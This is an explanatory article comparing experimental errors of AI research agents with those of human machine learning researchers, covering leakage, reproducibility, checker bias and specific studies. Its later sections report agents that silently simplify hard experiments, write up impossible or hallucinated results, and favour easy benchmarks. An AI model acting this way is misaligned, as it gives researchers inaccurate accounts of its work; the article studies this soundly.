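# Errors in machine learning experiments: AI research agents compared with human researchers

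## What it means to compare the errors of agents and humans

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans, codes and runs experiments itself and writes up the results. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, suits such agents well because its experiments are programs and need no laboratory. Human researchers in the field make many experimental mistakes, and so do agents. It is hard to tell whether agents make more mistakes than humans, or different ones, because people have mostly counted the two groups' errors in different material, in different units and with different checking tools.

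### From idea to paper

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from a broad topic to a finished paper without human intervention. In the ideation stage, agents read papers and public code, criticise candidate directions and draft a proposal around one hypothesis. The planning stage turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, in a format that software can check for missing or misplaced items. In the experiment stage, one agent works through the list one item at a time, and a second agent compares each execution plan with the proposal before it runs. In the writing stage, one agent links each central claim to the files that support it, and another drafts the text from those links. A shared workspace holds the proposal, the code, the results and the execution logs, which record what a program ran and what came out.

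The first public run lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers on 67 topics, at a cost of about $1,120 per paper. Tang and colleagues kept the weak papers and negative results in the collection, which makes it unusually useful for counting errors.

Many machine learning experiments test whether a new method beats an existing one, called the comparison method. The researcher splits the data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training data, and the researcher uses the validation data to choose among versions and settings. The researcher uses the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. This estimate is not valid if information from the test data reached the model earlier, a fault called leakage. Results also depend on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. The seed determines such things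 as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Because a different seed gives a somewhat different score, careful researchers repeat the experiment with several seeds and report the average and spread of the scores.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) builds the three-way split into a benchmark for AI systems. The model that designs the experiments sees the training data, the validation data and its validation score. A separate coding agent holds the test data and scores each submission on it, and the designing model never sees that score. The paper's audit still found forbidden shortcuts, most often training on the validation data, but none in the final submissions of the newest models.

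### What counts as an error

A fault in how a researcher ran, analysed or reported an experiment is an experimental error if it makes a stated result wrong or less well supported than the paper claims.

One is a reasonable choice. Two competent researchers can pick different datasets or measures and get different answers without either being wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had a language model search published AI papers for mistakes, and they instructed it to leave experimental design alone and look only for things with a clear right answer, such as a miscalculated table entry. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, met the same problem from the other side. They gave agents a research question from a published paper, withheld the paper's method and answer, and compared the agents' conclusions with the published ones. An agent that disagrees may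 simply have found something else. So Wang and colleagues sorted the claims that did not match, and plausible alternatives came to between 4.5% and 10.9% of them, depending on the agent. Most of the rest contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question. (The published finding counts as the truth here, so an error in the original human paper would show up as an error by the agent.)

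A failed run is not an experimental error either, unless someone reports it as a success. A negative result is not an error, and FARS writes up hypotheses that failed their tests as it would any other paper. How failures are counted can change an error rate a great deal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to execute, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The error rate is four in seven if only finished papers are counted, four in twelve if all attempts are counted, and nine in twelve if crashes also count as errors.

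Misconduct is narrower than error because it involves intent or at least recklessness, and nobody has a good way to establish either for an agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) instead sort wrong numbers by where they came from in *Beyond fabrication*. A number is fabricated if no experiment produced it, and misattributed if it came from a different experiment than the one the paper names. They warn that a number with no source in the agent's files may not be fabricated, since the agent may have computed it and never saved it.

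These boundaries affect the totals, and more than one total can fairly describe the same papers. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review the FARS papers, gave them the code and logs, and asked them to look for eight kinds of integrity failure. The reviewers recorded a formal violation in 16.7% of the 282 reviews, but they described at least one of the eight failures in the text of 44.0%, often as an ordinary weakness.

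### Error profiles

A single total also hides what kind of errors a researcher makes. An error profile describes how the errors are distributed over types, with the frequency, the severity and the ease of detection of each type. Here is an invented case, with errors per 100 experiments:

| Type of error | Researcher A | Researcher B | Usual severity | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number miscopied into a table | 14 | 3 | Low | The paper itself |
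| Minor setting misdescribed | 3 | 2 | Low | The code |
| Leakage from the test data | 1 | 8 | High | The code |
| Best of many runs reported as typical | 2 | 7 | High | The execution logs |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | | |

B made 15 errors that threaten the conclusion, and A made 3. But someone who has only the papers could find 14 of A's errors and 3 of B's, and would think A was the careless one. Real errors also vary in severity within a type, so a proper profile requires judging each error individually. Bianchi and colleagues had annotators review 263 confirmed mistakes, and they judged 86 to be substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or how a reader interprets it.

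How easily an error is detected depends quite closely on its type. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 recent machine learning papers and asked language models acting as peer reviewers to find them. The system with the best overall score caught 91% of the numerical errors and 58% of the citation errors. Omissions are harder still to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The seven that no system caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that all measures had been reported. If one group tends to omit information and the other tends to get arithmetic wrong, the second group will look worse under almost any check of the text.

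### Why raw rates mislead

Figures for humans mostly come from published papers, which their authors chose to submit and which then passed peer review. Figures for agents often come from everything the system produced. The FARS reviews suggest how much this difference could matter. Reviewers flagged an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6, which was both the acceptance threshold and the highest rating given. A filter at that threshold would remove most of the flagged papers without any change to the agent. These percentages probably overstate how well the filter would work, because the same person gave the rating and raised the flag, and a reviewer who finds an invented result will lower the paper's rating for it. Still, a comparison of unfiltered agent papers with conference papers partly measures the effect of the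 conference's selection process.

Error rates are also hard to compare when studies use different units. Bianchi and colleagues count mistakes per paper, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues label individual numerical claims. A claim-level rate is the share of reported results that are faulty, and a paper-level rate is the share of papers with at least one faulty result. If 2% of claims are faulty, independently of each other, then 18% of papers with ten claims contain a fault, and 64% of papers with fifty claims do. So a group that writes papers with more claims can have a higher paper-level rate even if it is just as careful with each one.

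Agents' errors are also easier to find because agent benchmarks often release the output files of a run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that these files are unavailable in conventional publishing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of sound and faulty cases, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Audits of the manuscript alone were right in 53.7% of cases, and audits with the workflow files were right in 81.5%.

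Agents also differ from one another. In FIRE-Bench, a better language model inside the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it) raised the average score from 31.9 to 37.9 out of 100. On a set of heavier experiments, however, the better model overran its time budget in three of five tasks, while a closely related model in another harness finished all five. Repeated runs of one agent on one task could give very different results, so a single run is weak evidence. These runs date mostly from August 2025, and the models are long out of date. Outdated results are common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several comparisons of agents with human researchers that were run only once, on models from 2024 and 2025, and found no later results for any of them.

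The amount of human help also varies, both in work credited to agents and in work credited to humans. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), people handled little more than logistics, such as credentials and faults in the software around the agents. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), the human authors had agents propose designs, write the experiment code and launch the runs, then reviewed each design and result themselves. It isn't obvious whether a mistake in that code should count as an agent's error or a human's. Older papers give a cleaner baseline for how often an error occurs in human research, but methods and code-sharing habits were different then.

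### How a checker changes the rate

Nobody observes the true error rate directly. What a study reports is the rate at which some checker, human or machine, raised a flag. Let $t$ be the true share of faulty claims. Let $r$ be the checker's recall, the share of faulty claims that it flags, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. The observed rate $o$ is then

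$$o = r\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

The first term covers the faulty claims that the checker catches, and the second covers the sound claims that it wrongly flags as faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to study AI judges, which are language models that grade or check work, but states it for correct answers instead of faulty claims.

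In another invented example, agents make 1,000 claims and humans make 1,000, and exactly 100 in each group are faulty, so the true error rate is 10% for both.

- The agents' claims go to a strict checker with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 faulty claims and 45 sound ones, for an observed rate of 12.5%.
- The humans' claims go to a lenient checker with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 40 faulty claims and 9 sound ones, for an observed rate of 4.9%.

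The agents now look two and a half times as error-prone as the humans. Even if the humans' true rate were 15%, the lenient checker would show only about 6.9%, and the agents would still look worse despite making fewer errors. An imperfect checker can overstate or understate the error rate, depending on the true rate. Lee and colleagues derive the true rate at which the bias changes sign, $f/(f + 1 - r)$ in this notation. For the strict checker this is 20%, so it overstates any true rate below that and understates any above it.

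With known $r$ and $f$ one can turn the formula round:

$$t = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

For the strict checker, this gives (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), which is the true 10%. But someone has to check a sample of claims by hand to learn $r$ and $f$, and published figures often include only part of what the correction needs. Litvak measured recall but not false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues report a recall of 60% on planted errors and a precision (the share of flags that were right) of 83.2%. Precision can be used in place of $f$, but it depends on how common faults are in the papers checked, so a value from one group of papers does not apply to another.

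The spread between real checkers is at least as wide as in the invented example. The systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on the same planted errors in machine learning papers found between 1.7% and 81.1% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 30 papers by agents that an AI judge had already graded for integrity, and graded them again with a second judge. The first judge had passed 6 papers and the second passed 12. Both judges were highly consistent when they repeated their own grading, so random variation does not explain the gap, and nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert. Attempts to reproduce a result can also raise false alarms. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers of a 2026 effort to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, withdrew a claim that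 one paper's result was wrong because their own reproduction had compared runtimes in different units.

Using one checker for both groups doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the checker may work better on one group than on the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark biology answers by two language models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared set of error rates, a comparison in biology came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. The same could happen when comparing agents with humans if an AI judge is less accurate on one group's papers than on the other's.

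### What a fair comparison needs

Agents and humans should do the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. The same checker should then examine both groups' work, and its recall and false-alarm rate should be measured separately for each group. The comparison should include either everything both groups attempted or only the work from each that passed the same review.

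TasteVal is a good model for the first condition. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and gave them the same budget as the models, 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the same coding agent to carry out their experiments. But the benchmark measures how good a score a researcher reaches and how quickly, and the shared coding agent, by design, removes the researcher's own coding errors. The benchmark also compares the best expert attempt on each task with a model's average over six runs. That is a sensible way to set a high bar for skill, but in a count of errors it would favour the humans, because only their worse attempts would be left out.

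Human baselines in AI evaluation have generally been poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. One likely reason is that several expert attempts at a full research task take weeks of skilled work. Large human studies are possible, however, as in finance, where 164 teams of researchers have tested the same hypotheses on the same data.

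## The human record: reproducibility failures, bugs and leakage in machine learning

Human researchers publish many errors in machine learning papers, and others were counting them well before AI agents wrote any papers. The counts vary widely. One review of brain-imaging papers found leakage in 15% of them, while an AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of a large sample of conference and journal papers. Much of the gap comes from what each checker looked for and had access to, so no single figure can serve as the human baseline.

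### Rebuilding experiments from the text

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to re-implement 255 papers, dated from 1984 to 2017, from their text alone, without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. An attempt counted as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Claims about speed were given some leeway, so if a paper claimed a 700-fold speed-up, a measured 300-fold one was good enough. One paper took four and a half years, on and off, to reproduce.

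Raff's failed reproductions are weak evidence that the papers were wrong. Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. The authors replied about 26 papers, and Raff reproduced 22 of those. Of the 24 papers whose authors never replied, Raff reproduced one. A reply may also have made Raff try harder, but the simplest explanation is that the text had left out something the authors knew. This fits Raff's recollection that the usual obstacles were unclear notation, missing steps, derivations left to the reader, and missing hyperparameters (the settings that a researcher chooses before training). Raff rarely suspected a false result or a seriously flawed implementation. Raff kept no record of the reasons at the time, so this account relies on memory.

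Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think Raff's 63.5% reproduction rate is probably too high, because he mostly chose methods for a personal software library and got practice at implementing them. They took the ten most cited empirical AI studies from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, using the original code where it existed. They reproduced six studies fully and five partly, failed to reproduce six, and got no result from the remaining five.

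Shared code made a large difference, although the sample is small. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies with public code and data, compared with five of the 15 with only public data. They also logged all 69 problems they ran into. The most common was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which affected 12 of the 22 studies. They recorded an error in the article itself only once, in a study they still reproduced at least partly.

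Some papers' scores can be reproduced, but their claims of progress fail because they compared the new method with weak alternatives. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are we really making much progress?*, examined 18 papers that applied deep learning to recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. According to the forum post *What we know about machine learning's replication crisis*, they could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort, and simple techniques such as nearest-neighbour matching could beat 6 of those. Gundersen and colleagues cite similar findings in other areas. Melis and colleagues found that an older type of language network, properly tuned, outperformed more recent ones, and Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that newer image generators consistently beat the original 2014 design.

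Henderson and colleagues (2018) documented several practices that make results hard to reproduce in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) cites that work for the problem that code can differ from its description in small, unreported ways that change the score.

In response, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, ran a reproducibility programme in 2019. Pineau and colleagues found that its author checklist was associated with more public code. A related effort, the ML Reproducibility Challenge, invites people to try to reproduce papers from the leading conferences and report the results. Conference checklists still ask for code without requiring it, and Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which 46% of articles claimed to release their code. Recent papers are therefore probably easier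 to rerun than those in either replication study, all of which date from 2017 or earlier.

Raff's failure to reproduce 36.5% of papers doesn't mean that 36.5% of them contain errors. A reproducer can run out of time, lack expertise or write a bug, as Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the original experiment was sound, because code that leaks test data will leak it again when rerun.

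### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own field. Leakage turned up in all 22 reviews and affected 294 papers in total. The list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers, at its last update in May 2024.

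They sort the faults into eight types:

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher scores the model on the data it learned from |
| Joint preprocessing | The researcher fills gaps or rebalances the data before splitting it |
| Joint feature selection | The researcher picks input variables by how well they work on all the data, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same record sits in both the training and the test set |
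| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The test set contains data from before the training set, so the model has learned from the future |
| Non-independence | The same patient supplies both training and test images |
| Sampling bias | The test set is unrepresentative, for example because it leaves out borderline cases of autism |

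Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not treat the last type, sampling bias, as leakage. They include it because it inflates scores in the same way as the other types.

The 648 papers are a minimum count. A rate can be calculated only for the 20 of the 41 reviews that state how many papers they covered. In those, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had a fault. The share varied from 18 of 122 papers in the brain-imaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction and all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The 55% should not be read as the chance that a randomly chosen paper has leakage, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most of the reviewers read only the papers, so they will have missed leaks that appear only in code.

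A bigger difficulty for a comparison with AI research agents is that this survey covers scientists who use machine learning as a tool, in medicine, genetics or law, and deliberately excludes research on machine learning methods. Methods researchers often work with public datasets that are already split, which removes some of the opportunities for leakage (though seven of the 22 reviews found problems even with standard datasets). The survey therefore provides a rough human baseline for an agent that analyses raw hospital data, but little basis for judging one that tests a new training method on a standard benchmark.

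### How the advantage vanished in civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan also audited research on civil war prediction themselves. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each input variable a single weight. Of the 124 papers in the initial search, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the same four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in top-ten political science journals.

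The 2022 preprint of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, examines each case. The most instructive is a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, who used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen war case a higher risk than a randomly chosen peace case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

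The leak came from the way Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the paper did not report, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test sets together and also used the outcome, war or peace, to estimate each missing value. The filled-in test values therefore contained information about the outcome that the model was supposed to predict.

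Kapoor and Narayanan show the effect on one variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original training data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values fell into two separate clusters, one for each outcome. The leak helped the random forest most because it is complex enough to learn that a narrow range of values means peace. Logistic regression has one weight per variable, so it can only learn that the risk of war rises or falls as the variable grows.

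The correction was to estimate the missing values from the training data alone and leave everything else as it was:

| Model | Reported AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

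After the correction, the random forest fell from first place to second, behind a logistic model from 2006. The corrected figures show that its reported advantage came from the leak. They are not good estimates of how well civil war can be predicted, because 95% of the test set's values are missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not defend that test set.

In a small simulation, Kapoor and Narayanan generated 1,000 war cases and 1,000 peace cases with a single input variable, deleted some of its values, and filled them in by the same faulty method. The more values they deleted, the higher the random forest scored on the supposedly unseen half of the data, even though less real information remained.

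The error spread to two later papers that reused the filled-in dataset. In one, correcting it lowered the best complex model's score from 0.91 to 0.75, below a logistic model's 0.79. In the other, the lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The fourth paper had a separate problem, which was that some of its input variables were proxies for the outcome. Two groups had published critiques of the 2016 paper, and its authors had responded with revised code, but the error remained. One of those critiques was among the papers that reused the contaminated data.

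Neither careful reading nor a rerun would have exposed the error. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the flawed analysis and got an AUC of 0.95 for the random forest, close to the published 0.94. That counts as a success under the narrow definition of reproducibility, which only requires the same code and data to give the same result. They therefore call a finding reproducible only if the analysis is also correct. They add on their page that a reproducibility failure means the evidence falls short of the accepted standard or supports a narrower claim, not that the claim is wrong.

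Four in twelve is one of the few human error rates that comes from reading code. But the sample is tiny and covers only one area of political science. It also includes only papers whose authors shared everything, and authors who share nothing may well be less careful.

### Mistakes in the published text

Some errors can be detected from the paper alone because the reported numbers have to be consistent with each other. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examined 49 papers on software defect prediction, which uses machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Every yes-or-no classifier produces four counts: correct alarms, false alarms, misses, and correct all-clears. The usual performance measures are all calculated from these counts, so a reader can often use a few of the reported measures to work out the others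 and check that they match.

Of 2,456 reported results, 262 (10.7%) were inconsistent. Another 715 lacked enough information for a full check, and excluding them raises the rate to 15%. Sixteen papers had inconsistent results. Seven made the statistical error of running many significance tests without tightening the threshold to compensate. (At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests on pure noise should produce about five "significant" findings.) One paper had both faults, so 22 of the 49 papers (45%) contained a demonstrable error.

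These faults seem to cluster in particular papers. The median paper reported 12 results. If inconsistent results were spread evenly, about three-quarters of papers that length would contain at least one, but Shepperd and colleagues found them in only 16 of the 35 papers they could check. The check can't identify the cause of an inconsistency, and many may be trivial errors, such as a miscopied digit.

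Several of the same researchers have since studied the field again with a larger, random sample. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 427 issues, with only one paper free of them. This total overstates the problem, because the nine kinds of issue include a paywall and a missing link to the data. Other issues are serious. In 24 papers the model was not tested on unseen data, which is the first type of leakage in the table above, and in seven more the auditors could not tell whether it was. Of the 46 papers that used significance tests, 18 (39%) did not correct for running several, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) in the earlier study. Practice may have improved, but the two samples are too different to be sure.

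*To Err Is Human* has the largest count. Bianchi and colleagues ran their AI checker, built on GPT-5, over 2,500 randomly chosen papers: 1,600 from the conference ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 to 2025). One model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that looked substantive. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR.

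Correcting for the checker's precision of 83.2% would lower the average of 4.66 per paper to about 3.9 real mistakes, and correcting for its 60% recall on planted mistakes would then raise it to about 6.5. Both corrections are rough because the study's own authors judged the flags, all 60 papers they checked had at least one flag marked as substantive, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The label "substantive" is even less reliable. Among the confirmed mistakes, the AI applied it to 76 and the humans to 86, but they agreed on only 62.

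Few of these mistakes are experimental errors, so a human baseline of 4.66 errors per paper would be far too high to compare with a count of agents' faulty experimental results. Mistakes in mathematics and formulas made up 54.0% of the total, mistakes in the text 31.4%, those in tables and figures 9.3%, and wrong cross-references 5.3%. Some of the mathematical mistakes are severe, but they aren't faulty experiments. In an ICLR 2020 paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Flags on tables and figures come to about 0.4 per paper. Some of the mistakes in the text also concern experiments, such as a dataset described as 100 times larger than it was.

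The checker reads only the PDF, so it can't verify what the code did. It can detect that a paper gives 500 training steps in one place and 1,000 in another, as happened in one ICLR 2022 paper. If the paper had given 500 in both places and the program had run 1,000, the checker would have missed the error. It would also miss most leakage. In the civil-war papers, it would probably have found nothing worse than a few slips in the formulas.

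### Papers against their code

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to make machine learning research easier to verify, notes that authors leave out implementation details for lack of space, and that it is not uncommon for the code to differ from the paper's description. Some authors raise their scores with extra processing, such as averaging several models, and barely mention it. Methodological mistakes in the code can also invalidate an experiment without leaving any sign in the paper.

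Good counts of such errors are scarce. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 171 reports on attempts to reproduce a single paper with public code, mostly for the ML Reproducibility Challenge. A language model extracted 132 possible mismatches between paper and code from the reports. Manual checks confirmed 65, and 50 remained after further checks against the code itself. The researchers added 42 more from complaints users had posted on code repositories. In one example, the paper describes a network that rescales its internal signals by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1.

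In 55% of the cases the code did something different from what the paper described, and in the rest either the code or the paper left out a step. The mismatches most often concerned the core algorithm or the loss (the quantity minimised in training). Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest ordinary causes, such as one person writing the code and another the paper, an author simplifying the text for readability, or a late change to the code never reaching the manuscript.

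The 50 mismatches found in 171 reports don't give a prevalence rate, because the people who wrote the reports were trying to get a result and noted mismatches only when they happened to notice them. The dataset also excludes plain bugs by definition, since a bug is a fault in the program regardless of what the paper describes. It therefore doesn't count bugs that change a result unnoticed, which are the errors most worth counting.

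AI tools should make such audits easier. *ReproBridge* (November 2026) includes an audit in which agents extracted what each paper required and then inspected its code without running it. The agents reported 73 high-severity contradictions across 25 papers. One paper gives a learning rate (the size of each update to the model) of 0.0001, while the released scripts and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001. Anyone can confirm a contradiction like this by comparing the paper with the files, but finding out whether it affects the paper's conclusion would require retraining the model.

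An automated audit will also miss a lot. The best of the 22 language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of the real mismatches. The models had the most trouble when the paper omitted something, and human readers also get the least help in those cases.

The human record is therefore uneven. It has large samples of mistakes visible in the papers themselves, a rough picture of leakage in the applied sciences, and very little on bugs in the code of mainstream machine learning papers. Reviewers can often read agents' code and logs, as they could for the FARS papers, so agents' bugs are easier to count.

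### How human are recent human papers?

Any count of human errors that includes papers from the last few years may also include mistakes made by language models, which many researchers now use to write code and draft text. Some authors disclose this use, as in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, and others do not. Bianchi and colleagues do not separate papers written with AI from those written without it, so nobody can tell from their data how many of the mistakes in a 2025 paper came from a person.

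Bianchi and colleagues report that mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. Longer appendices do not explain all of the rise, since the NeurIPS figures also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. AI assistance may have contributed, but it could also have reduced mistakes by catching slips before submission, and much else changed over the same years. Bianchi and colleagues point to deadline pressure and to growth in submissions, which at ICLR went from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026.

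If the AI-written parts of human papers contain the errors that agents typically make, recent papers will probably make the human and agent error records look more alike than they are. Papers written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 mostly avoid this problem, so the 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 and the 4.1 at ICLR in 2018 are close to purely human figures. So are the results of Raff, of Gundersen and colleagues and of Shepperd and colleagues, who all studied papers from before 2019.

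But older papers cannot show how well today's researchers would do without AI. Measuring that would require recruiting researchers and controlling which tools they use, and few researchers still work without AI.

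## Bugs, leakage and selective reporting in agents' experiments

AI research agents make several errors that human researchers made long before them. Agents write bugs for the usual reasons, but also for a less common one. When stuck on a hard experiment, they often build an easier one instead. The one controlled test for leakage in the strict sense found none, although it used unusually clean data. Selective reporting looks like the most serious of the three problems, because some agent systems choose what to report by looking at the test scores, and an agent can repeat a run many times with almost no labour.

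### Bugs and simplified experiments

In 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana announced the first version of its AI Scientist, a system meant to produce a whole machine learning paper automatically. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran it with a 2024 language model on a small recommender program. Five of its twelve experiments never ran. The system had up to five attempts at the code for each idea, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same program.

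The experiments that did run had worse problems. One tested a lower-energy variant of cross-validation, in which a researcher splits the data into several parts, or folds, and tests the model on each part in turn. The plan was to try the variant with 2, 3, 4 and 5 folds, but the code kept the number at 2, and the system never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The variant came out ahead, which Beel and colleagues call impossible, because it can save energy but cannot by design beat the full procedure. In another paper, the system presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, although memory use had gone up. A person can easily write bugs like these, but the AI Scientist also wrote up the impossible result when a competent researcher would probably have gone back to the code.

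In *EXP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents ran experiments, 29.38% of the failures at the execution stage came from the software environment, such as a missing library, and 23.84% came from faults in the script, such as a model name that the library did not recognise. These bugs stop the program, so few of them will reach a paper. The agents also left out parts of the method, including standard techniques for making a model more robust and a step that should have filtered the questions. These omissions are much more dangerous because the experiment still runs and produces a score.

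Agents can leave out parts of a method because they simplify it when they get stuck. One team saw this repeatedly when it had a chain of six agents work on four research ideas. When the training of a planner based on tree search kept timing out, the coding agent cut the method down step by step until only a basic actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, was left. In another project, one mistake in the comparison method led the agents to abandon the idea they were testing. Three of the four ideas failed, and the one that succeeded needed no model training. The team did not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so the results can't be used to compare agents' error rates with those of human researchers.

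Human papers also differ from their code, perhaps only because an author simplified the description. An agent can simplify the experiment itself. If the agent that writes the paper then works from the original plan, the paper will describe a method that was never run. The plan check in FARS comes before the run, so it may miss departures from the plan during debugging.

By August 2025, when Wang and colleagues ran most of the agents in FIRE-Bench, the main weaknesses were research planning and conclusion formation, and no longer coding, at least on light experiments. These two stages accounted for most of the errors in all four agents. Typical errors were a method that departed from what the question required and a conclusion broader than the evidence. The researchers traced each wrong or missing claim in an agent's conclusions to the stage where the error began: research planning, implementation,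 experimental execution or conclusion formation. They distinguished 16 types of error within these stages. A language model read the full record of each run and proposed a label with evidence, and the researchers then checked the label.

One task was to test whether language models show racial bias when they read medical notes. The published study had removed every racial indicator from the notes and then added back a single label, so any change in the model's predictions had to come from that label. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained demographic clues, so their experiments could not isolate the effect of race even if their code was correct. Two of the agents scored zero on this task in every run.

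The small share of coding errors partly reflects the choice of tasks, most of which involved querying an existing language model without large-scale training. On a set of heavier experiments that analysed neural networks, Wang and colleagues found that the most common type of failure shifted from planning to implementation and execution. Their method also assigns each faulty claim to the earliest stage where something went wrong, so a bug isn't counted if the experiment was already badly planned.

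None of this shows whether agents write more bugs per experiment than people do, because nobody has a good count for people. There is better evidence that their errors have different causes. Agents seem more willing than a careful human to replace a hard experiment with an easier one and proceed as if they had run the original.

### Choosing datasets and measures

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: poor choice of benchmark, leakage, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues examined.

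On a well-known dataset, a language model may do well because it saw the answers in training. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, so they could change one at a time and measure the effect on the systems.

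To study how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled their order in every run. Each system had to pick four and was shown the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 of 1,000 research plans. Of its choices, 47.1% fell in the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. When the researchers removed the existing scores from the instructions, that share fell to 18.0%.

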